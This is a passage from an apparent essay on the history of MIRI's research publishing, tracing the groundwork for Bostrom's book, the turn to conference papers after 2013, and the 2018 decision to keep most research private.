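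Some of the groundwork for the book was informal too. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the book would cover only a small part of what researchers at the two institutes had worked out in conversation, and that it would probably take Bostrom more than two years to write. By October 2013 Muehlhauser had a nearly complete draft and was starting a reading group on it with people from MIRI's workshops. Like many academic papers, the book had expert readers well before publication. If the Institute lost time, it was probably because nobody there wrote an organised, book-length account for academics in the years after 2008.

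### From conferences to secrecy

MIRI moved closer to academia after 2013. It left most of its strategy work and community building to other organisations, and held workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists. Muehlhauser said in the October 2013 conversation that one reason was that academics took much more interest in technical research than in strategy. Yudkowsky still favoured quick, informal publication, however. He planned to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

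The works that Soares cites in his comments on the reviews give a rough picture of what MIRI published next. Six papers from 2014 to 2016 by its researchers and their collaborators appeared in conference or workshop proceedings, including those of a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty. Another four are preprints, and none is a journal article. MIRI was in a hurry, and conferences suited it because they have fixed dates.

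Karnofsky's criticism may have encouraged this change, but it did not start it. Muehlhauser said he was working on the organisation's faults before the critique appeared, and the Institute's first journal articles came out the same year. The Institute also had more money and staff than before, and mathematical results fit into conference papers more easily than broad arguments about the future.

MIRI changed course again in November 2018, when Soares announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it specifically decided to publish it. He worried that some results could help others build dangerous AI. He also wanted researchers to be free to think without considering whether each idea was safe to share or spending time explaining it to outsiders.

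This policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that the research depended on fast public release. If it had, MIRI would have been slowing its own work when it considered the problem more urgent than ever. Secrecy fits better with Yudkowsky's older view that a very small group would do the decisive work. The policy suggests that saving the researchers' time mattered more than getting results to the public early, though it does not prove that Muehlhauser's argument was wrong in 2011, when the Institute badly needed recruits and advanced AI seemed further away.

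Secrecy also removes a check that blogs had provided. When Yudkowsky posted a mistake, readers could correct it within days, but they cannot correct a result they never see. Secret work does not help an organisation's reputation either. In 2012 Muehlhauser joked that "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about" would not convince many people that the Institute could do research. Even in the 2016 reviews, the outside experts never assessed logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.
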